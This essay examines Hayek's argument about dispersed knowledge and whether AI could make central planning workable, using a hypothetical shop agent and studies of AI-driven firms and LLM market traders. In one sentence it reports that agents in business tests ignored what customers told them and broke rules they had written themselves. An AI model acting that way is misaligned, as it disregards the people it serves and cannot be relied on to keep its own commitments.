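Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts about what people want, what resources exist and what people can make from them. These facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. If one mind had them all, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic, and economists had already solved that problem on paper.

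Hayek used the word "planning" for any connected set of decisions about resources, so a shopkeeper plans just as a ministry does. The political dispute of his day was whether one authority should plan the whole economy or many people should make their own plans. He thought the answer depended mainly on which arrangement made fuller use of what people already knew.

Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best command of science, but much useful knowledge concerns what he called the particular circumstances of time and place. One person may know that a machine is idle, or that a warehouse has surplus stock that could cover a late delivery. Hayek also gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is rarely in textbooks, and much of it is out of date within a week.

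A central office could ask for reports, but these usually arrive as statistics, which combine things that differ in place, time and quality. Suppose two shops in a chain each sell an average of 50 sandwiches a day, so head office sends 50 to each. One day, a school sports day next to one shop raises demand there to 80, while a road closure cuts demand at the other to 20. Although the average was right, the chain sells only 70 sandwiches, throws away 30 and turns away 30 customers, which the two managers could have prevented with a phone call.

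Hayek added that economic problems arise only because things change, and that steady totals can hide the changes. A shop's monthly sales may hardly vary because someone finds another supplier each time one fails to deliver. An observer who saw only the totals might conclude that the shop needed no managing.

The person on the spot should therefore often make the decision, but that person also needs to know how it fits in with what everyone else is doing. Hayek argued that prices supply this information, and he used tin as an example. Suppose tin costs $20 a kilogram until a flood closes a mine, and then the price rises to $26. For a food company, switching from tins to glass jars is worthwhile once tin costs more than $24. For an electronics company that uses tin in solder, no substitute is worthwhile unless the price passes $60. The food company switches and the electronics company keeps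 using tin, so the remaining tin goes where it is hardest to replace. Neither company has to know about the flood, and nobody has to collect the $24 and $60 thresholds in one place.

The two companies would have done the same if the price had risen because of a new use for tin on another continent. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause didn't matter, but it often does matter to a long-term planner. If the price the shop pays for milk rises by 20 per cent, the agent should wait if the cause is a strike that will end on Friday, but look for another supplier if the dairy has closed for good. Today's price may be the same in both cases. Futures markets can help tell them apart, but few small shops can look up next year's price for milk from a local dairy.

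Hayek also pointed out that even a mind with all the facts would use something like prices in its own reasoning. Suppose the last metre of shelving adds $30 a week to the shop's profit. The agent can then treat $30 as the weekly price of a metre of shelf and drop any product that earns less than that per metre, without reconsidering the whole range.

### The dispute over socialist planning

Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, had started the dispute 25 years earlier. He argued that a society with an extensive division of labour could not survive without the price system. If the state owned all the steel, land and machinery, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Planners then couldn't tell whether a railway was worth the steel it used.

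The socialist economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, and state managers would treat these prices like market prices. Abba Lerner, also a socialist, stressed that prices lead people who pursue their own interests to act in the general interest. By 1945, prominent people on both sides agreed that a complex economy needed prices of some kind, and Hayek thought the remaining differences were intellectual rather than political.

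One of these disagreements was with Joseph Schumpeter, who had written that consumers who value finished goods thereby also value the means of making them. Hayek called this untrue. A customer who will pay $4 for a sandwich doesn't know what a tonne of flour is worth, because its value also depends on the harvest and on what else people could do with the flour. Only someone who knew all these facts could work out the flour's value from them.

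Lange's board would need less knowledge, mainly reports of shortages and surpluses. But it would have to set separate prices for the same goods in different towns and weeks, and change them as quickly as local conditions changed.

### Four obstacles

Hayek's argument combines several difficulties, and more intelligence helps much more with some than with others.

| Obstacle | Example from the shop | Kind of claim |
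|---|---|---|
| Computation: finding the best plan when all the facts are known | Planning orders of 3,000 products for a year | Mathematics about computing time, plus estimates of the size of an economy |
| Communication: getting the facts to the planner | Dividing market stalls with another trader | A theorem about the worst case |
| Concealment: people have reasons to hide what they know | Buying a used coffee machine | A theorem about one buyer and one seller |
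| Discovery: nobody knows the facts until people try something | Finding out whether commuters would buy breakfast | A claim about the world |

A claim about the world needs evidence. A theorem's conclusion is certain if its assumptions hold, so how well it applies in practice depends on how closely those assumptions match the case.

### Computation

Suppose somebody did give a planner all the facts. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would then need to plan the Soviet economy. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. The planner gives each product a weight, and the computer looks for the quantities with the highest weighted total that the available labour, materials and machines allow. With the best general methods Shalizi knew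 of, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on them, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

According to one count, the Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could handle that many quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only a thousand places, there would be 12 billion quantities, and computing a single plan would take about a thousand years, even with Shalizi's generous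 assumption.

A rougher plan would still take centuries to compute. Accepting an error of 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent halves log(1/ε), which cuts the time from a thousand years to five hundred. Computing only the best prices and letting managers choose the quantities would not help either, because, as far as Shalizi knew, that takes as long as computing the plan. The planner could divide the country into a thousand regions, each of which would take a second to plan separately. But the regions need the same workers and materials, so their plans would clash unless they took account of each other, for instance by trading. Shalizi remarks that each region's computer would then be very much like a firm.

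Fixed costs make the problem harder. A delivery van costs almost as much to run half empty as full, and the shop can't hire four tenths of a fridge. Linear programming assumes that costs rise in proportion to output. Similar methods work, with somewhat more computing, when each extra unit costs more than the last. But Shalizi knew of no efficient general method for problems with fixed costs, or for other cases where producing more makes each unit cheaper.

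Better machines and methods reduce this obstacle. The thousand-year figure dates from 2012 and depends heavily on the exponent of 3.5. With an exponent of 2.5, the same plan would take about a year, and with an exponent of 2, about 12 days. In a reply to his critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi described the difficulty as one of scale, not principle. He wrote that this kind of planning is entirely possible when the planners have good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited scope.

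The shop's problem is limited. Ordering 3,000 products each week for 52 weeks means choosing 156,000 quantities, and a desktop computer in 2012 could handle about 80 times as many in minutes. The shop also has a clear objective, because market prices let the agent compare the profits on different products. A planner for the whole economy would have to decide how many towels to give up for one more nappy, and make billions of similar choices on behalf of people who disagree. To choose well, it would need to know what all those people want.

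### Communication

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, worked out how much people must communicate to find the best way of dividing a set of goods among them. This is difficult because the value of one good can depend on which others come with it. A trader may want two market stalls side by side but have no use for either alone. Three stalls make seven possible combinations (three single stalls, three pairs and all three together), and L stalls make 2^L − 1, which is more than a billion for 30 stalls.

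Nisan and Segal proved that any method that always finds the best way to divide L items among traders must, in the worst case, communicate at least 2^L − 1 numbers. One trader would need that many numbers to value every combination of items, so choosing questions cleverly can't guarantee less communication.

People might settle for something less than the best. If there are two traders, selling all the stalls as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. But any method that guarantees more than half needs at least

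L! / ((L/2)!)²

bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The formula gives the number of ways to choose half of the stalls.

To see why, suppose the shop agent and a florist are dividing four stalls. Each makes nothing from fewer than two stalls and $1,000 from three or more. With exactly two, a trader makes $1,000 if the pair suits them and nothing otherwise. There are six possible pairs, so six yes-or-no answers describe which pairs suit a trader. The traders can make $2,000 together only if the stalls can be split so that each gets a pair that suits them.

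Suppose the florist likes a pair exactly when the agent dislikes the pair it would be left with. No division then makes more than $1,000, but changing any one of the agent's answers from no to yes would make $2,000 possible. A method that leaves out one of the six answers could therefore miss the better division.

With 40 stalls, there are 138 billion ways to choose half. Nisan and Segal calculate how long typing that many bits would take at 200 keystrokes a minute. The last column shows how long two computers would take to send them over a line that carries a billion bits a second.

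| Stalls | Minimum number of bits | Typing | Fast line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 2 hours | 0.0002 seconds |
| 40 | 138 billion | 164 years | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 141 million years | 4 years |
| 80 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 128 trillion years | 3 million years |

Machines that exchange messages quickly can therefore handle 40 stalls easily, but every ten more stalls multiply the work by nearly a thousand. Greater intelligence doesn't lower the bound, because it counts messages and already allows everyone to use them as cleverly as possible. Honesty doesn't lower it either, because Nisan and Segal already assume that everyone answers truthfully.

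Nisan and Segal's bound applies to methods that must work whatever people want. A planner that already knows something about people's wishes may need far fewer messages. If the stalls are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes a trader want another less, one price per stall is enough. If the stalls are identical, traders care only how many they get, and a good approximation needs very little communication even for thousands of stalls. An agent that could predict people's wishes from their past behaviour could also ask fewer questions, but it would sometimes guess wrong. For some patterns of wishes, even the average amount of communication is enormous, though Nisan and Segal don't claim these patterns are realistic.

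Most of the shop's stock is easy to plan for because one carton of milk is as good as another. Staff shifts are harder because one cashier may want to work both Monday and Tuesday or neither, while another can work Tuesday only if her sister has that day off.

These results partly support Hayek's view of prices. Nisan and Segal proved that any method that finds the best division also reveals prices at which each person would choose their own share. But when the value of a good depends on which others a person gets, the method may need a separate price for every combination and every person, rather than a single price for each good, such as tin. Earlier economists had proved that ordinary prices need the least communication, but only for economies without fixed costs or indivisible goods.

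### Concealment

Real traders may have reasons to lie. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the simplest case, in which one person owns an object and another might buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. They proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, and no sale otherwise, unless it makes somebody expect to lose by taking part or an outsider adds money. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap.

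Suppose the shop agent wants to buy a used coffee machine from a café owner. The machine is worth somewhere between $0 and $1,000 to each of them, with every value equally likely. If they traded whenever it was worth more to the agent than to the owner, their combined gain would average about $167, or 1/6 of the $1,000 maximum.

One procedure is for each of them to write down a price. If the agent's offer is at least as high as the owner's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Honest prices would produce every worthwhile sale, but an owner who would accept $500 has a reason to ask for more, since a higher price only sometimes loses her the sale. Let s be the machine's value to the owner and b its value to the agent. In the best equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither of them can improve on alone, they write down

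asking price = (2/3)s + 1/4

offer = (2/3)b + 1/12

If the machine is worth $500 to the owner and $800 to the agent, the owner asks for $583, the agent offers $617, and they trade at $600. If it is worth $700 to the agent, the agent offers only $550, which is less than the owner asks, so there is no sale, although both would have gained at any price between $500 and $700.

They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. Writing d for the difference b − s, the average gain is

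∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64

or about $141. That is 84 per cent of the possible $167, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure without outside money does better in this case. The agent and the owner miss 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit them both, but these are the sales with the least to gain.

If an outsider charged the agent what the machine is worth to the owner, and paid the owner what it is worth to the agent, neither could get a better price by lying. But if the machine is worth $500 to the owner and $700 to the agent, the outsider would have to add $200. On average the subsidy would be $167, as much as the average gain from the trade itself.

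The agent and the owner could instead agree in advance to trade at $500 or not at all. This also removes the reason to lie, but reduces the average gain to $125. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) showed that private information prevents at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

More intelligence alone would not get the agent round the theorem, because the theorem covers every bargaining procedure and already assumes that both sides choose their best strategies. The agent could get round it with more information. If it somehow learned that the machine was worth exactly $500 to the owner, it could offer slightly more than that whenever the machine was worth more to the agent. The owner would then get almost none of the gain, so she has a good reason to keep that figure private. Competition can also help, because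 the loss shrinks towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a serious barrier to mutually beneficial agreements, including in negotiations over several things at once, such as the terms of a job.

People also conceal things from planners who give orders. A factory manager who admits to spare capacity may get a higher target next year. Shalizi notes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners about their resources. Optimisation methods can cope with random errors in the data, but these lies bias the data in favour of the people who supply it.

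### Discovery

In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that some of the facts a planner needs would remain unknown without competition. People hold races, for example, because they don't know who will win. Hayek thought people have to discover through competition which things are goods, which are scarce, and how much others value them, whereas economic theory usually starts from a given list of scarce goods.

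Hayek also described skills that people could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency". Such skills are tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. A baker can feel when dough has risen enough, but she can't write instructions that would let a beginner do equally well. Hayek was thinking above all of the ability to spot opportunities. The baker may not see a use for a spare oven until the price of pastries goes up.

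Tacit knowledge already exists, so a planner might get some of it without words, by watching the baker at work or tasting her bread. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make much more of it available to a single organisation. But watching people more closely can't give a planner facts that don't exist yet.

Suppose the shop agent is trying to predict whether commuters would buy breakfast if it opened at six. The shop has no sales records for that hour, and most commuters have never thought about the question. Some who say they would come may never do so, while others may get into the habit after a friend recommends the coffee. The café across the road may respond by opening at half past five, though its owner hasn't yet considered it. The agent can make a forecast, but it has to open the shop at six to find out what would happen.

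A more intelligent agent can need fewer attempts. If one new idea in ten works, ten independent trials give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. An agent twice as good at choosing ideas would have a 67 per cent chance after five. It would still have to run those five trials, and each would take as long as customers took to respond.

Hayek admitted that this kind of claim is hard to test, because nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter without a complete list of the facts it could have discovered, and nobody has one. He relied on a broad historical comparison, which he thought showed that societies that use competition discover more than others. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, replies that the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, so competition to innovate is ambiguous, not simply beneficial.

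The argument also supports trials better than it supports separate competitors, because one company can try ten ideas in ten shops. But the company is less likely than a stranger with some savings to try an idea that all its managers think is foolish.

### Planning within a market

Hayek argued against planning a whole economy from one centre. An agent that plans a year ahead for one shop is one of the many separate planners he thought an economy needed. It can leave the baking to the baker, and it doesn't need to know why sugar has become expensive.

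Markets don't do all the coordinating, either. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers give instructions. Shalizi also argues that prices alone can coordinate an economy only under extreme conditions, and that they reflect people's needs only as far as people can pay, so a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread.

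The obstacles grow as an agent takes over more of the economy around it. Suppose the shop agent buys the bakery that supplies it. Before, the agent paid $1.50 a loaf and could go elsewhere if the baker raised her price. Now she works for a salary, and the agent has to estimate what another 50 loaves a day would cost. She may exaggerate the extra work, or may not know how much there would be until she tries. The agent can still check her answer against what other bakeries charge. If it owned every bakery, mill and shop in the country, it would have no outside price to check against.

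## Whether AI can bring dispersed knowledge to one place

If the shop agent buys the bakery, it gets the ovens but not the baker's knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI that can do all the mental work people do could change this by turning much of her knowledge into records and reading far more records than any human manager could. They expect such AI to move decisions from the people on the spot to headquarters.

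### Who should own the café

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree who will own the cafés, and then each chooses how much effort to put in. For example, a manager might spend her evenings learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can require this, because nobody can describe in advance what she will need to learn. The three then earn money together and bargain over how to divide it.

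A manager who owns her café can bargain to keep more of what her effort earns, because she could leave and run it alone. If headquarters owns the café, she would leave with nothing, so she has less reason to spend her evenings learning.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the money by the Shapley value, a standard formula that imagines the parties joining in a random order and pays each one what it adds on average. Let v be what a little more effort from a manager is worth when she and headquarters run her café without the other one. Alone, she could earn only a share α of this. If headquarters directs both cafés together, the same effort is worth λ times as much, perhaps because the cafés can share stock and staff. Her reward for the extra effort is then

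αv/2 + v/6 + R, if she owns her café

λv/6 + R, if headquarters owns both

where R is her reward in the cases where she joins last, which is the same either way. Headquarters always has a stronger reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if it also gives the managers a stronger reason, which it does when

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could earn 40 per cent of v on her own, joint control has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.2.

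Hayek's argument, in the terms of the model, is that local knowledge changes the result. Suppose a café is worthless without what its manager knows, and she can't pass this on. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when that café's manager is absent, so λ drops out of the comparison. Managers who own their cafés still have more reason to make an effort, and headquarters has the same reason as before. Local ownership is therefore better, however much the cafés might have gained from coordination.

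If AI can record what a manager knows, headquarters can own that record as well as the café. The original condition then applies again, so a large enough λ favours the centre.

### A chain of ten shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI can make knowledge transferable. It can digitise paper records, and it can study recordings of people's conversations, or even their eye movements, to learn skills they can't explain. It can also find patterns that no person would notice, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Perhaps only a local shopkeeper once knew how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now see this in its sales data.

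Headquarters also has to process what it receives. If it owns N shops but can process information from only K of them in time to coordinate them, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives the value that λ has to exceed in a chain of ten shops.

| Shops headquarters can handle | If managers could earn 20% alone (α = 0.2) | If managers could earn 60% alone (α = 0.6) |
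|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Suppose coordination raises the value of a manager's effort by half, so λ is 1.5. With α at 0.2, the condition holds once headquarters can handle nine of the ten shops. AI could plausibly provide that capacity. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, models in 2025 could read from a few hundred to about two thousand pages at once. If each of a hundred managers wrote a page every evening, one model could read all the pages together. Hayek's head office received only averages, partly because nobody there had time to read the full reports.

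The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when λ is too low to meet it. But some of the assumptions favour the centre. With more than two shops, the formula includes the gains from coordination only when headquarters owns the shops. Independent owners can also coordinate, for instance through a franchise or a buying group, and the more they do, the less central ownership adds. The formula also has assumptions that favour local owners. It assumes that a shop gains nothing from being in the chain if headquarters can't handle it, whereas a real chain could choose to centralise only the shops or decisions it can manage.

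The model also treats knowledge as an asset that somebody can hand over once, but a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood goes out of date, so someone has to keep learning. The model compares people's effort under each arrangement, not the quality of their decisions, so it doesn't show whether an AI at headquarters would order the right sandwiches.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. Machines do worse on rare cases with little data, and people are still better at reading a face or handling delicate objects. Distance can also keep decisions local. A rover on Mars often has to act by itself because signals take several minutes each way. The law may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge even when the law doesn't require one. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

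### Knowledge can also move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that people at headquarters have tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a written manual, while people at headquarters know how to market the business and manage suppliers. Goldfarb argues that AI could give franchisees these skills, and they might then no longer need the franchise. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does.

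In the model, this means that AI raises α as well as K. If headquarters can handle all ten shops in the chain and λ is 1.5, the condition for central ownership holds only while α is below about 0.41. It fails if AI raises α to 0.6, so that managers can earn 60 per cent of the value alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can weaken the case for central ownership in this way, though they think strong links between shops would still favour it.

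Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. He also notes that online marketplaces already give millions of small sellers payment systems, delivery and sales analysis, while the sellers still make the business decisions. His argument depends on AI spreading widely. Early signs supported him, as 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

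The marketplaces are a mixed example, though, because a seller may choose her own products and prices, but the marketplace decides which products customers see first. Whether such a system counts as decentralised depends on which decisions one looks at. The same is true of the one-person, billion-dollar company that Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb says it could equally be a sign of decentralisation.

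### What has happened in firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find early support for all three, mostly from evidence on the spread of ordinary computers.

Their clearest cases are from American retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the system had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. In both cases, head office took over many local decisions with technology far weaker than today's. But both are well-known successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

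The figures on industries are broader but less direct, because they measure shares of sales and employment rather than who makes decisions. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent now. Single-shop retailers' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. But a large chain may let its managers choose their own stock, and chains can also grow by getting lower prices from suppliers or buying rivals. Firms that invest heavily in information technology do grow more, according to research the paper cites, but mainly in sales rather than staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

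Studies of decisions inside firms have more mixed results. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied manufacturers in America and Europe. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with better software for planning production, while both workers and plant managers had less in firms with better data networks. This is probably because software helps people on the spot solve problems themselves, while a network makes it easier to ask head office. AI can do both, so its effect is hard to predict from either result.

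A US Census Bureau working paper, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, examines a technology closer to AI. It compared more than 25,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. Over that period, many began using data to predict things like demand. Headquarters generally decided which data to collect, and where it did, it delegated fewer decisions to local managers. This is what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect. But factories in stable industries used prediction most, and stable conditions may make central control easier even without prediction.

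Work from 2026 mostly concerns layers of management. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies, which found that they had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. This doesn't show who now makes the decisions. If a chain dismisses its area managers, the organisation chart will look the same whether headquarters or each shop starts setting opening hours. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) similarly argues that expert knowledge from AI flattens a firm's hierarchy only if the firm also gives workers the authority to act on it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the biggest changes were still concentrated in companies that were quick to use new technology and already had advanced digital systems.

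Farach, who works at Microsoft, also suggests why a headquarters with AI might reach a limit. In his model, each worker takes up a fraction c of a manager's time:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γA)

Here c₀ is the fraction without AI, A is the amount of AI the firm has and γ is how effective it is. The floor f is the part that AI can't remove, because it consists of important decisions that nobody can easily test beforehand. If c₀ is 0.1, a manager can supervise ten people. If f is 0.02, even unlimited AI lets her supervise at most 50, and if f is zero there is no limit. Farach hasn't measured f in any firm, but he cites a test of AI models at points where work could go in quite different directions. The models chose correctly 62 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21 per cent when it would emerge only after much more work.

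*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) hypothesizes that the more effective a firm's AI is and the more data the firm has, the more it will centralize decisions, leaving most workers with less autonomy. None of the 2026 work described here measures whether current AI systems have moved decisions up or down within firms.

### Knowledge that arises only in exchange

Phelan and Wenzel (2023) conclude in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* that even unlimited data wouldn't solve a planner's problem, because markets do more than combine information that already exists.

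The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes this case with the example of the Walkman, which Akio Morita of Sony launched in 1979 over the objections of others in the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no survey could have revealed the demand beforehand. The essay also argues that trading changes what people want and know, so a planner who replaced the market would change the economy that the plan was supposed to describe.

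This is a strong argument against predicting everything from old data, but a weaker one for leaving decisions to people on the spot. Morita had co-founded a large company, and he overruled people below him. He turned out to be right once the product was on sale, but the decision to try it came from headquarters. A headquarters run by AI could also launch a product despite discouraging surveys, if it was willing to act on a guess and could survive being wrong.

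The essay also makes an argument about judgement. A bank manager senses that something is wrong when she meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan, but she couldn't list the signs she noticed. Someone might train an AI on recordings of many such meetings, but people would have to decide what to record, and they might leave out the handshake or the pauses. The essay claims that more computing power can't close this gap, because the manager interprets what she sees through years of experience and has her own reputation at stake.

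A bank could test that claim by having managers and an AI judge the same applications, granting some loans regardless of their advice, and checking whose judgements better predicted which borrowers repaid. The AI might do better without sensing anything the way a manager does. The essay concedes that driving also depends on skills drivers can't explain, and that self-driving cars now perform well, but it considers social judgement a different kind of task. That may be true, but the essay gives no measurements to support it.

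Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, a stock of known facts, from knowledge, which people create as they act in a particular situation. He argues that AI can process information but has no access to knowledge, since it works outside the market. This is a reasonable objection to an AI that sets production targets for a whole country. But the vending machine agents bought from suppliers, set prices and found out what sold. An agent that trades, even badly, takes part in the process Davidson describes.

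### Watching, asking and experimenting

An AI can replace a human decision-maker without knowing everything. It only has to decide better than the person or office that decides now, or nearly as well and more cheaply. Readers of the Cosmos Institute essay made this point in their replies. One accepted that a fully planned economy was unlikely but thought society could become far more centralised. Another worried that governments with better sensors and language models could plan much more than they do now, and do a lot of damage.

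Present planning is fairly easy to improve on in some places. A system that read both managers' messages could avoid the head office's mistake of sending 50 sandwiches to each shop. It could also watch the shelves and learn that one shop sold its last sandwich at noon. It could ask a thousand customers why they left without buying anything, follow up on their answers, and read every reply in full.

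A central AI can also create knowledge by running trials, as competition does. Suppose opening early, at six, adds $50 a week to an average shop's profit, but each shop's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $400 and varies independently between shops and weeks. A single shop that compares eight early weeks with eight ordinary ones gets an estimate with a standard error of $200, which is far too large to reveal a gain of $50. A chain that opens 200 shops early for eight weeks and leaves 200 similar ones alone gets a standard error of about $14, so the centre can detect a gain that no local manager could have detected from her own shop.

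The result is an average, though, and it may hide that early opening works very well beside hospitals and loses money everywhere else. The manager of a shop beside a hospital may already know this. The chain can find it out too, but only if somebody thinks to record what is near each shop and there are enough hospital shops to compare. Trials also take time, and a company can use them only for decisions it can repeat, such as setting opening hours in 200 shops, and not for one-off decisions such as buying its largest rival.

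Having the facts isn't enough either. In the business tests described earlier, agents ignored things customers told them and broke rules they had written themselves. An AI at headquarters with those faults could run its shops badly even with excellent records of every one.

### How people respond to being modelled

People may behave differently once they know that somebody uses their behaviour to make decisions about them. Suppose a retail chain's AI reads the evening notes from 100 shop managers. Twenty shops are short of staff, and their managers say so. The AI learns that a complaint about staffing always means a real shortage, and headquarters starts sending extra workers to anyone who complains. Soon 60 managers complain, although only 20 shops are short. Only one complaint in three now reflects a real shortage, so what the AI learned from the old notes is a poor guide to the new ones.

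The AI can check the complaints against the length of the queues, but then a manager who wants more staff has a reason to let the queues grow. Each check makes deception harder without removing the motive. Customers can respond in the same way. If an app offers discounts to people who haven't visited for two weeks, some regular customers will stay away until the discount arrives.

The data can still be useful. In the Census Bureau study, factories' performance targets became more accurate as the factories used prediction more. Gaming matters most when people gain a lot from misleading the centre and the centre can't check independently. Readings sent directly by a fridge sensor, for example, don't depend on a person who might gain by misreporting them.

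In a 2023 article quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether Hayek would be happy with central planning if planners had vastly more computing power. His later work gives another reason for doubt, which is that people may stop learning, and this has little to do with computing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who learn for their own purposes and add to general knowledge as they do so. For example, a café manager who works out why her salads don't sell may learn something that helps every café.

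If an AI gives her good advice about her own café, she has less reason to work this out, and other managers lose what she would have discovered. In the model, when people reduce their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear, so more accurate advice can leave everyone worse off. The harm comes from advice that replaces learning, whereas better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model, so the result supports some kinds of centralisation. The result is theoretical, and an AI that ran its own experiments could replace some of the lost knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out this loss of knowledge, though they too worry that centralisation would weaken people's reasons to learn.

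These people will have AI too. Robson and Tosi argue that a planning AI would need to model every other AI, including how each of those models all the rest, and that this is impossible. This objection is too strong for most planning, since a shop can set a sensible price without reconstructing its rival's reasoning. When the shop agent and the café owner bargained over the coffee machine, each allowed for the other's strategy, and this still led to a definite pair of prices.

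Their point is stronger where a planner's advantage comes from knowing more than other people. If only the shop agent has AI, it might work out from the café owner's messages and accounts that she would accept $500 for the machine, and offer barely more than that. If she has an AI that writes her messages and keeps her accounts private, the agent has to guess again. The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved then applies, however capable both systems are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that machines can also multiply the number of situations that other machines have to plan for. A chain that could predict its customers and suppliers well in its first year with AI might find them harder to predict in its fifth, when they are using AI to decide what to buy, what to charge and what to tell the chain.

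## Acting through people and agents who hold the local knowledge

To sell good bread without knowing how to bake, the shop agent has to find a baker, offer her terms she will accept, and notice if the bread gets worse. A planner can benefit in this way from a great deal of knowledge that it never collects, though every method of doing so has drawbacks and can fail.

### Reading prices

An agent can look up a price with almost no effort and, as in Hayek's tin example, respond to a change in it without knowing the cause. But a price is only as informative as the trading that produces it, and AI agents may soon do much of that trading.

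*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reran a 1962 market experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good over five rounds. Each buyer knew only the most it could pay, and each seller knew only the least it could accept. These limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 on both sides. In theory, the market should settle at six trades a round at $2.00, for a combined gain of $7.50. Nobody told the traders this price, but the people in the original experiment got close to it within a few rounds.

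| Traders | Spread of prices around $2.00, first round | Same, last round | Share of the possible gain, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |

In its worst round, the GPT-5.4 market achieved only 36 per cent of the possible gain, or $2.70. Its traders often changed their offers by one cent at a time and never closed the deal. The smallest model did best, though Struski and colleagues note that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size. If agents like these set the price of milk, the shop agent would learn less from that price.

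### Buying expertise

The agent can also pay for knowledge, for instance by calling a repairer when a fridge stops working. But it may be unable to judge the advice, so it could pay for a new compressor when the fridge needed only a fuse, and never find out.

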